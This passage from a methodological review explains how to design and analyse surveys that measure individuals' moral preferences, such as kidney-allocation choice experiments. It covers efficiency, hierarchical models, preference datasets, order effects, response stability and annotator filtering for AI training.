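*Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) recommends finding the features by searching the literature, consulting experts and testing drafts in interviews or focus groups. If a designer leaves out a feature, respondents may guess at it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants chose which patient should receive a kidney. The patients differed in life expectancy and number of dependants, and the researchers set every patient's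 age at 40 to limit what participants could assume from those two features.

Suppose the designer settles on four features with three levels each:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy after the transplant | 5, 15 or 25 years |
| Time on the waiting list | 1, 3 or 5 years |
| Dependants | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Drinking before the illness | heavy, moderate or rare |

The levels should be realistic, but far enough apart to affect people's choices. Many designers of chatbot surveys leave this to chance, because they take several replies from a language model without checking how they differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grieving user. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but their choices can't reveal this difference if the model never writes a religious reply. Across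 21 language models, a set of four replies to an everyday prompt included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers told a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of situations that are alike in all but one morally relevant feature. For example, two patients might have the same life expectancy, waiting time and drinking history, while one has two dependants and the other has none. A person's choice suggests whether dependants count in a patient's favour, but not how much.

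The designer can also give a person the same choice twice, changing one background feature for both patients the second time. If the answer changes, that feature may be the reason. The change may also be noise, which is why *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated choices about which patient should get a kidney on ten occasions over two weeks.

Contrast sets are easy to interpret, but each one tests a feature with the other details fixed at one set of values. Whether a patient has dependants might matter little to someone choosing between two patients who will each live another 25 years, but a lot if each will live another five.

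### Conjoint analysis and choice experiments

Conjoint analysis is a family of methods for inferring how much weight people give each feature from their judgments of whole options. In a discrete choice experiment, also known as choice-based conjoint analysis, people choose between options that differ in several features. The analyst finds the weights that best explain the choices, using the Bradley–Terry model for pairs or its extension for larger sets.

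Four features at three levels give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible patients, and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs. Nobody could answer them all, but the survey only needs enough answers to estimate the weights on the features. If each step up a feature adds the same amount of utility, and the features' contributions add up, there are only four weights, called the linear main effects. Allowing every two features to interact adds six weights, one for each pair of features. If the designer also drops the assumption of equal steps, there are eight main effects and 24 pairwise interactions.

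Designs for the smallest model, which has main effects only, are popular. The review *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* covers 27 choice experiments, of which 17 used such a design and five used one that also allowed for pairwise interactions. Some simulations had suggested that common designs work well even when interactions exist. Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009), in *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, show that those results depended on the particular utilities simulated and don't generalise well.

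Many choice experiments measure only a group result. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines the usual one, the average marginal component effect. In the kidney survey, this effect could be how much more often people choose a patient with two dependants than one with none, averaged over the other features and over respondents. Opposite preferences can cancel out in this average, as they do in pooled comparisons. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) analysed choices between immigrants and found that one cluster of respondents cared little about country of origin, while others favoured Germans and ranked Iraqis last, a difference that an overall average would have blurred.

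Such studies can be large. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals built from three yes-or-no features. The researchers compared subgroups of respondents, such as the political left and right. This shows how the subgroups differ on average, but not how much people within each one disagree.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used only eight patient profiles in its survey, so each of the 289 participants could judge all 28 pairs. Because everyone judged every pair, the data contain the joint distribution of answers for that sample, but the researchers pooled the choices to estimate one Bradley–Terry score per profile. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), objects that a single set of scores assumes people have similar preferences,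 although the answers varied greatly.

### Interactions within one person

An interaction appears only when the designer compares two trade-offs. Leaving drinking aside, let $L$, $W$ and $D$ be a patient's levels of life expectancy, waiting time and dependants, counted in steps from 0 to 2, and suppose a person's utility is

$$u = w_L L + w_W W + w_D D + c\,L D$$

An extra step of life expectancy is then worth $w_L + cD$, so its value depends on the number of dependants whenever $c$ is not zero.

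Suppose that when Clara chooses between patients with no dependants, ten more years of life expectancy balance two more years of waiting. When each patient has two dependants, ten more years balance four more years of waiting, perhaps because she is thinking of the children. Comparing the two trade-offs reveals an interaction that neither reveals alone. Each step is ten years of life expectancy or two years of waiting, so $w_L = w_W$ with no dependants and $w_L + 2c = 2w_W$ with two, which makes $c$ half of $w_W$.

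David's trade-offs are the reverse of Clara's, at four years for patients without dependants and two years for patients with them. If half of a population resembles Clara and half resembles David, the average is three years in both cases. A designer who gave each version to a separate group would conclude that there was no interaction, even though each person's trade-off depends on whether the patient has dependants.

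Survey designers have to pick a few interactions in advance because there are too many to test all of them. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) counts more than 11,000 three-way interactions in one simple description of a data set on moral dilemmas. For the Canadian survey in *Patient preferences for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec*, researchers chose the interaction between quick appointments and continuity of care because earlier studies had reported tensions between them.

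### Which pairs to show

Ten weights require at least ten suitably varied pairs, but some sets of pairs are much more informative than others. The usual measure is D-efficiency. The analyst first calculates an information matrix for each set,

$$C = \sum_k P_k(1-P_k)\,x_k x_k^{\top}$$

where $x_k$ lists the differences between the two patients in pair $k$, and $P_k$ is the chance that a person chooses the first patient. A larger determinant of $C$ means more precise estimates overall. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, give the efficiency of one set relative to another as

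$$\left(\frac{\det C_1}{\det C_2}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is the number of weights. A set with a relative efficiency of 0.5 needs twice as many answers to reach the same overall precision.

A small example has only two weights, one for life expectancy and one for waiting time. Each set below contains two kinds of pair, and each person sees each kind twice. The entry (+2, −1) means the first patient is two steps ahead on life expectancy and one step behind on waiting time. The last two columns give efficiency relative to set C.

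| Set | Pairs | If both weights are 0 | If both weights are 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, −1) and (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (+1, −1) and (+2, −1) | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| C | (+2, −1) and (+1, −2) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (+2, 0) and (0, +2) | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Every question in set A trades one step of life expectancy against one step of waiting, so the answers reveal only the difference between the two weights. A person who gives both features a weight of 1 gives the same answers as a person who gives both a weight of 3.

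When both weights are zero, every choice is a coin toss and $P_k(1-P_k)$ is always 1/4. The determinants for sets B and C are then

$$\det C_B = \frac{10 \times 4 - 6^2}{16} = 0.25 \qquad \det C_C = \frac{10 \times 10 - 8^2}{16} = 2.25$$

The square root of 0.25/2.25 is 1/3, so a collector using set B would need three times as many answers. The pairs in set C are better because they point in more distinct directions.

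Set D consists of contrasts in a single feature. It looks best if we assume that people care about neither feature, but if both weights are 1.5, about 95% of answers favour the patient who is ahead. Answers this predictable provide little information about how large the weights are. Designers therefore often estimate likely weights from a pilot study first. *Heterogeneous HIV Testing Preferences in an Urban Setting in Tanzania* used pilot estimates to reduce 10,296 possible pairs of tests to 72 questions, then revised the questions about halfway through, using the answers of the first 202 participants.

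Many designers also remove pairs in which one option is at least as good on every feature. In the kidney survey, this would remove 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs if everyone agreed that longer life expectancy, longer waiting, more dependants and less drinking all count in a patient's favour. But people may disagree about this in a moral survey. Some might think dependants or drinking should make no difference, so it seems wise to keep a few of these pairs.

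The formula also assumes that people answer hard questions as carefully as easy ones. Across 44 experiments, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008, *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*) found that people answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose. The set with the highest calculated efficiency may therefore not give the best data.

### Blocks and reserved situations

If the set is too long for one person, the designer can divide it into blocks and randomly assign each person to one. In the review of screening studies, experiments with blocks averaged 650 participants answering 10 questions each, while those without blocks averaged 230 participants answering 20. Blocks reduce fatigue, but nobody answers questions from more than one block, so the joint distribution of answers across blocks stays unknown. Louviere, Street and colleagues add that when people see different sets,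 an analyst can mistake differences between the sets for differences between the people.

For the kidney survey, a designer might choose 48 pairs and divide them into three blocks of 16. Every block should vary all four features and contain both halves of any contrast, so that the same person answers both. Everyone would also answer eight common pairs, which allow direct comparisons between people in different blocks. Each person would give 24 answers, more than twice the number of weights but still few if the answers are noisy.

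The analyst could set aside four of the common pairs, estimate each person's weights from the other 20 answers, and then predict the four. If the predictions are no more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the majority answer, the analyst has learned little about individuals from the survey. The analyst could also compare the predictions' accuracy with how often people give the same answer when asked again, since it is hard for predictions to exceed that rate.

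### Best–worst scaling

Asking for both the best and the worst of three or more items gets more information from each situation. Mühlbacher and colleagues describe three forms of this method, known as best–worst scaling:

- The designer lists considerations, such as waiting time and dependants, and asks which matters most and which matters least.
- The designer describes one patient and asks which characteristic is the best reason for giving them the kidney and which is the worst.
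- The designer describes several patients and asks who should come first and who should come last.

A person's score for an item is the number of times they pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. Standard regressions on everyone's answers give only averages. The individual scores rank considerations, but they don't show how many years of waiting would balance ten years of life. Choice experiments can, but only for the levels in the survey. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* points out that choice experiments alone can't establish that one feature matters more than another in general.

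With four options, a person can pick the best, the worst and then the better of the remaining two. These three answers give a full ranking, which implies a choice for all six pairs. Louviere, Street and colleagues used such rankings to estimate 12 weights for each of 12 students, who each judged 16 sets of four flights. The students differed greatly over airlines, food and type of plane, but their individual weights didn't predict first choices significantly better than one shared set of weights. This was because fares, stops and travel times determined most choices, and the students largely agreed about those. Six implied choices also provide less information than six separate answers, since one mistake in a ranking can affect several of them.

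### Borrowing strength from the group

When each person gives too few answers to estimate their weights separately, analysts often use a hierarchical model. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a group distribution, usually a normal (bell-shaped) one, and estimates that distribution and everyone's weights together. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* explains that this method, unlike older ones, doesn't require each person to judge more options than there are features.

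For a single weight, the hierarchical estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2 \times \text{own estimate} + s^2 \times \text{group average}}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the weight between people and $s^2$ is the error variance of the person's own estimate. With few answers, $s^2$ is large and the result is close to the group average. As the person gives more answers, their own estimate counts for more.

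Hierarchical estimates can hide a minority because they pull each person's estimate toward the group average. Suppose that 95% of people give dependants a weight of 1 and 5% give them a weight of −2. The group average is 0.85 and the variance is about 0.43. If each person's own estimate has an error variance of 1, the average hierarchical estimate for someone in the minority is almost exactly zero. People who feel strongly that dependants should count against a patient would look as if they didn't care. Four times as many answers would bring the average estimate to about −0.95, which has the correct sign but is less than half the true strength.

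In *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023) acknowledge that the standard model, which assumes a single normal distribution of preferences, may mask separate groups. But it was highly robust when they simulated populations with several groups. They also describe models that combine several normal distributions, some of which determine the number of groups automatically. In an earlier comparison on 11 real data sets, a model of that kind predicted best and the standard model came second. The standard model is a reasonable start, but good average accuracy doesn't rule out large errors for a group that makes up 5% of the population. A designer who cares about minorities should also fit a model with several groups and check how well each model predicts the reserved answers of people who often disagree with the majority.

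### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website of the 2010s that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A session contained 13 randomly generated dilemmas, each a choice between two groups of characters, such as elderly pedestrians and a child in the car. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, an average of only 14 each.

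*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) described the dilemmas with 18 features, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. One session gave 13 answers, too few to identify a person's 18 weights without information from other people, and far too few to estimate the 153 possible pairwise interactions for any individual. Because the dilemmas were random, two visitors rarely faced the same one. Researchers could therefore compare country averages but could seldom compare two people directly.

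Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model to get round the shortage. The model estimated which weights are correlated, so a person's choices about infants could inform the estimate of how much they value pregnancy. The researchers used each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. The hierarchical model became more accurate as they added more people from the group, but a model that treated each person separately didn't improve. The extra accuracy therefore came from knowledge of the group, and it doesn't show that eight answers reveal much about how one person differs from the rest of the group.

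### Existing collections

Later collections have more answers per person, but they differ in how far people answer the same questions.

| Collection | People | Answers per person | Overlap between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 comparisons | One person per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts |
| IndieValueCatalog | 93,279 | Average of 242 | The same 253 questions |
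| Twin-2K-500 | 2,058 | 500, plus 88 repeats | The same questions, apart from experimental variants |

PRISM contains conversations between people and chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that every rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries described their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. They then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models. This makes PRISM useful for comparing a person's stated values with their ratings.

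Community Alignment, the collection by Zhang and colleagues, covers five countries and combines shared prompts with prompts that participants wrote. Participants chose among four replies that the researchers had made diverse, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. It is better suited to studying individuals than the other chatbot collection.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) created IndieValueCatalog by turning questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". In the dataset, 15,819 people have a valid answer to every question. It offers the widest view of which values go together in a person, but most of its statements don't ask anyone to give up one thing for another.

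*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Americans in four waves about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and purchases. The last wave repeated 88 questions. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 finished all four, which took them 2.4 hours on average. Because the records keep an ID for each participant, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) could later ask participants new questions and match the answers to their old ones.

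### Predicting a person's new answers

A person's earlier answers help predict new ones, but sometimes less than the headline figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues asked language models from 2024 to predict a person's answers after seeing up to 200 of that person's other answers. On the version with two-sided statements, GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographic facts alone and 63.5% with 200 answers. Always choosing the most common answer scored 65.0%.

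GPT-4o didn't make full use of the information in the data. Taking the majority answer among the people whose earlier answers were most similar scored 73.7%, and a much smaller language model trained on other people's linked answers scored 74.7%.

Toubia and colleagues gave a language model a person's answers from the first three waves, except those to the questions they had reserved. Its predictions were 71.7% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. On the same measure, people's repeated answers scored 81.7% against their earlier ones, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The researchers report that the model reached about 88% of human retest accuracy. That figure is high partly because guessing already scores well, and the model closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and retest. It also missed some large differences between people. About 45% of participants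 refused a risky vaccine in one hypothetical choice, but only 4% of their simulated counterparts did.

A pooled model sometimes predicts people's answers better than a separate model for each person. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) trained models on 30 answers per person to Moral Machine dilemmas. The pooled model was 77% accurate with each of two types of neural network, while the individual models averaged 79% with one type and 67% with the other. Pooling can work better when people mostly agree, because the pooled model has far more data to learn from.

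In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one language model to turn some of a person's answers into a short written description of their values, called a value profile, and a second model to predict the person's other answers from it. They measured how much the profile, the answers it was based on, and demographic facts each improved predictions for people whose data they had not used in training.

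The earlier answers helped most. Profiles kept over 70% of that benefit in each of the four larger data sets. Demographic facts generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong guide. In one of the four data sets, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as if it were a person, rather than using linked answers from real people. The evidence about individuals therefore comes mainly from the other three, which cover political opinions, hate speech and toxic language.

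Researchers can also use profiles to group people even when no two people have answered the same question, which would suit a collection like PRISM. For political opinions and toxic language, two groups kept more than half of the useful information, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. For hate speech, groups kept much less, so people's differences there may be harder to sort into a few types.

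People can read a value profile and correct it, which they can't easily do with a list of numerical weights. They may need to correct it because several sets of values can fit the same answers, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

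## Separating lasting values from effects of order, comparison and mood

One situation in a survey can change how someone answers the next, and the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. The methods described so far instead treat each answer as a separate measurement of values that stay the same during the survey. Anyone who links answers therefore has to work out how much of a pattern comes from the person's values and how much from the survey's order, format and timing.

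### Order effects

People, including those with doctorates in philosophy, judge the switch and footbridge cases differently depending on which they see first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, using 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

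Each participant rated two cases in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always the switch case. The other was either a version of the footbridge case, here called push, or a case called drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a man into the boxcar's path. In drop, as in push, the man's death is the means of saving the five, but nobody touches him.

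| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Each case's rating moved towards the rating of the case before it. Switch moved most, from slightly good to slightly bad. As a result, order changed how many people rated the cases differently. Among people who saw switch first, 24% gave switch and push the same rating, compared with 45% of people who saw push first. For switch and drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. A survey with one fixed order would have produced only one figure from each pair and would not have revealed the effect of order.

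Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who said they knew these cases, had expertise in them or already held a stable opinion. Of the 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between these groups wasn't statistically significant. Recruiting experts or asking people to think a little longer is therefore unlikely to remove order effects.

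Some changes of order seem to have little effect. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), participants judged whether breaking a rule was acceptable and answered evaluation questions about the case. The researchers detected no effect of question order in any of 25 scenarios. They suggest that people already make the same evaluation in their heads when they judge. The questions were also about the case being judged, so there was no earlier verdict on a different case to influence the answer.

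### Carry-over and the wish to look consistent

Carry-over is the influence of an earlier task on a later answer, and it can occur even when the tasks differ. *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017) reports an experiment with two games, one about sharing money and one about cooperating with another player. Some participants saw a moral nudge, a short prompt that draws attention to moral norms, in the first game only. In the second game, average prosocial behaviour was 36.8% for people who had seen a nudge and 30.9% for those who hadn't.

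Among the 537 people analysed, none of the four separate comparisons between a nudge and its control was statistically significant, so the evidence for any particular nudge is weak. Still, a designer who puts an ethics questionnaire before a set of choices should allow for the possibility that it affects those choices.

One explanation for carry-over is that people want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing may worry that approving of diverting would look arbitrary. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some support for this when they asked about a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to cause a death as a means than as a side effect. In their first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The follow-up didn't reproduce this difference, as the figures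 were 59% and 62%.

In the follow-up, 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing push, compared with 50% after seeing drop. The doctrine treats push and drop alike, so it gives no reason for the difference. People who had recoiled from the physical contact in push may have adopted the doctrine because it justified a distinction they had already made. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't measure motives, and sincere reasoning from cases to principles could produce the same pattern.

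### Judging options side by side

Seeing two options together can reverse which one people value more. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

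Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Similarly, a reader can judge the tone of a chatbot's reply without any comparison, but may notice a missing warning only when another reply includes it. Pairwise comparisons may therefore give weight to features that a user, who normally sees one reply at a time, would overlook.

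### Within-subject and between-subject designs

The economists Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Michael Kuhn set out the trade-off between the two designs in 2012. In a within-subject design, each person serves as their own comparison, so lasting differences between people don't blur the result. If two ratings vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$ within a person, a between-subject study needs

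$$\frac{2}{1-\rho}$$

times as many people to measure the average difference with the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs four times as many. The drawback, apart from carry-over, is that people may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

Between-subject designs have a weakness that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum demonstrated in 1999. He asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another group to rate 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. People probably compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. A person who sees only one situation still compares it with something, but the researcher doesn't know what that comparison is.

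Researchers collecting linked answers can use separate groups only as a check, so they have to decide how much of the budget to spend on those groups.

### Detecting carry-over

The simplest precaution is counterbalancing, or showing the situations in each possible order equally often, or in random order. This lets researchers measure the average effect of order but doesn't remove it. Across both orders, participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up rated push 5.3 and switch 3.7 on average, a gap of 1.6. Their first answers alone averaged 5.5 and 3.2, a gap of 2.3. Pooling the two orders therefore made the distinction look about 30% smaller than it was in first answers.

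People's first answers give the marginal distribution for each situation without influence from earlier answers. Answers from a separate group that sees only one situation are also unaffected by the expectation of more. If later answers have the same marginal distribution, earlier answers haven't shifted the averages.

It may still have changed the joint distribution. Suppose that 50% of people approve of each of two policies and that their views on the two are unrelated. They would give the same verdict on both 50% of the time. If 20% of people repeat their first verdict, the approval rate for each policy stays at 50%, but agreement between the two verdicts rises to 60%. Neither counterbalancing nor a separate group would reveal this, and an analyst would conclude that people who approve of one policy tend to approve of the other.

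Spacing out the questions can reveal whether a person's first verdict influences the second. The designer randomly assigns some people to judge both policies in one sitting and others to judge them a week apart. If a week is enough for the first verdict to lose its influence, agreement falls from 60% in the first group to 50% in the second. But people's views might also drift over a week, which would reduce agreement. To measure drift, the designer needs repeat items, which show the same person a situation again, often with the layout changed to make it harder to recognise.

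Repeat items can also help detect the influence of mood and surroundings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an experiment in which the smell of a cleaning product affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction. If someone's answers agree within a session but differ between sessions, the cause could be mood, or it could be memory, since people remember an answer better after ten minutes than after three days. A short question about mood in each session would help separate these explanations.

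### Repeat items over two weeks

The kidney experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, are a good model for using repeat items. The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they made 60 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the 60 were repeat items. The researchers expected three of these to divide people and three to be easy. Each repeat item appeared once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

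Many people dropped out, and the analysis covered the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who made at least 300 of the 600 choices. The researchers measured response stability, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated item.

| | Easy choices | Choices meant to divide people |
|---|---|---|
| Study One | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Study Two | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

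In Study Two, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on divisive choices and 1% of the time or less on easy ones. In Study One, only one of the choices meant to be divisive did divide people, and they departed from their usual answer to it about 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial choices across the studies. Individuals varied a lot. Some people in Study Two chose each patient equally often in a divisive case, while five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeat item.

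A stability of 86% overstates how often two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same divisive choice would agree, because either one could be the unusual answer. Based on the average and spread for one such choice in Study Two, the two answers would differ about 20% of the time. A survey that asks only once can't show whether the answer it gets is the person's usual one.

The measure also depends on the number of repeats. Someone who answers by coin toss will average 75% stability after two answers, 69% after four and 59% after twenty. These averages are above 50% because chance often puts one option ahead. A stability of 75% from two answers could therefore come from random answering, and figures from studies with different numbers of repeats aren't comparable.

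Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In Study Two, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time on any repeat item. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. In one divisive case, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers.

How close the two patients were in the person's own eyes predicted stability better. The researchers estimated each person's weights with a Bradley–Terry model and calculated the difference between the patients' scores. On divisive choices, answers were more stable when this difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. This is a problem for survey design, because close choices provide the most information about a person's weights but also the least stable answers.

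The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed 73.4% of the time. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions with the same simulated person agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the real participants' shortfall from 100% could therefore come from fitting a model to 60 choices, and the rest suggests that people changed how they decided.

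### Noise or moral change

People may change an answer by mistake or because they have thought the matter over. In interviews about kidney allocation reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their opinion of a feature while reasoning aloud. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two revised their view on whether dependants should count. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began using it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. If only their choices were recorded, these people would look inconsistent.

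Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish moral change from noise with a larger sample. Their 404 participants completed three to five sessions, up to three days apart. Each session had 60 choices between kidney patients described by eight features, and six items appeared twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and they did so more often when each patient had the advantage on several features.

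The researchers divided people at the median on two measures: response stability, and how well models from successive sessions agreed. This produced four groups:

- The 147 people who were stable on both measures gradually relied on fewer features.
- The 49 people with stable answers but changing models also relied on fewer features over time, though they started with more.
- The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout.
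- The 153 people who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the estimated weights on them changed considerably between sessions.

The cut-offs are medians, so about half the people would count as unstable on each measure no matter how steady the whole sample was. Random answers could also explain much of the last group's behaviour, since a noisy set of 60 choices produces different estimated weights each time. This group answered faster than the third group, which is consistent with random answering.

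The gradual simplification in the first two groups is harder to interpret. People may have worked out which features mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have become tired and started skipping information, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation applies to an individual from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to ask people for their reasons.

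Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of the four sessions tested, the unstable group's error rate also rose as more choices separated the prediction from the training data. Giving recent answers more weight would help if these people's views were changing, but if their answers were only noisy, it would discard useful data.

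### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Some unstable answers may not come from any view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea from survey research to AI training. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political questions at different times. People give such answers, known as non-attitudes, because someone has asked and they want to be helpful or avoid looking ignorant.

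Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, each with its own remedy:

| Type | What it is | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The answer reflects confusion or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen participants |
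| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Use it for training |

They also propose four tests of consistency: whether a person rates the same item alike at different times, whether they rate equivalent wordings alike, whether they make the same choice when the order of two replies is swapped, and whether their answers to different items about the same value fit together. Someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all four, even if the collector wanted to know whether replies were emotionally supportive.

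In the PRISM data set of chatbot conversations, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of which content could give rise to a preference. PRISM participants could see replies from several models together, so the same greeting may have scored higher when the other replies were worse.

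To study the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some participants may have seen a real difference.

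### Whether to remove inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering out inconsistent annotators affects harm labels. They repeatedly drew five people at a time and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Removing the more inconsistent half of the annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency wasn't just random scatter around a shared opinion.

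However, this filter uses a person's ratings of all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeat items. It divides the variance of those ratings by the variance of random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rates everything on the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme doesn't help predict their ratings.

Suppose Erin gives every prompt about privacy 80 and every prompt about insults 20. Farid gives serious cases 80 and mild ones 20, whether they involve privacy or insults, and would give the same ratings next month. Erin's ratio is 0 and Farid's is about 1, so the filter keeps Erin and removes Farid, although his ratings are stable and he pays more attention to the details. People who judge prompts one by one might also find fewer of them harmful than people who react to the theme, which could explain part of the 13-point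 difference. PluriHarms can't resolve this because nobody rated the same prompt twice.

The paper's appendix reports that, in the same simulation, 17 labels changed when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the group, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. Part of the effect may therefore come from using any half instead of the full group. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

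Filtering on questions that are repeated exactly would be fairer, but it could still exclude people who are thoughtfully undecided. Someone who sees strong arguments on both sides of a question may answer it differently on two occasions, while someone who has never considered the other side gives the same answer every time. The people who changed their minds in the kidney interviews would be among the most likely to be removed. If undecided people also tend to be more moderate, removing them would make the remaining group look more certain and more extreme than the population.

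Removing people for inconsistent answers is much easier to justify when the questions have a clear answer than when they are hard. Someone who changes their answer to the easy kidney choices, where nearly everyone is 99% stable, probably isn't weighing deep considerations.

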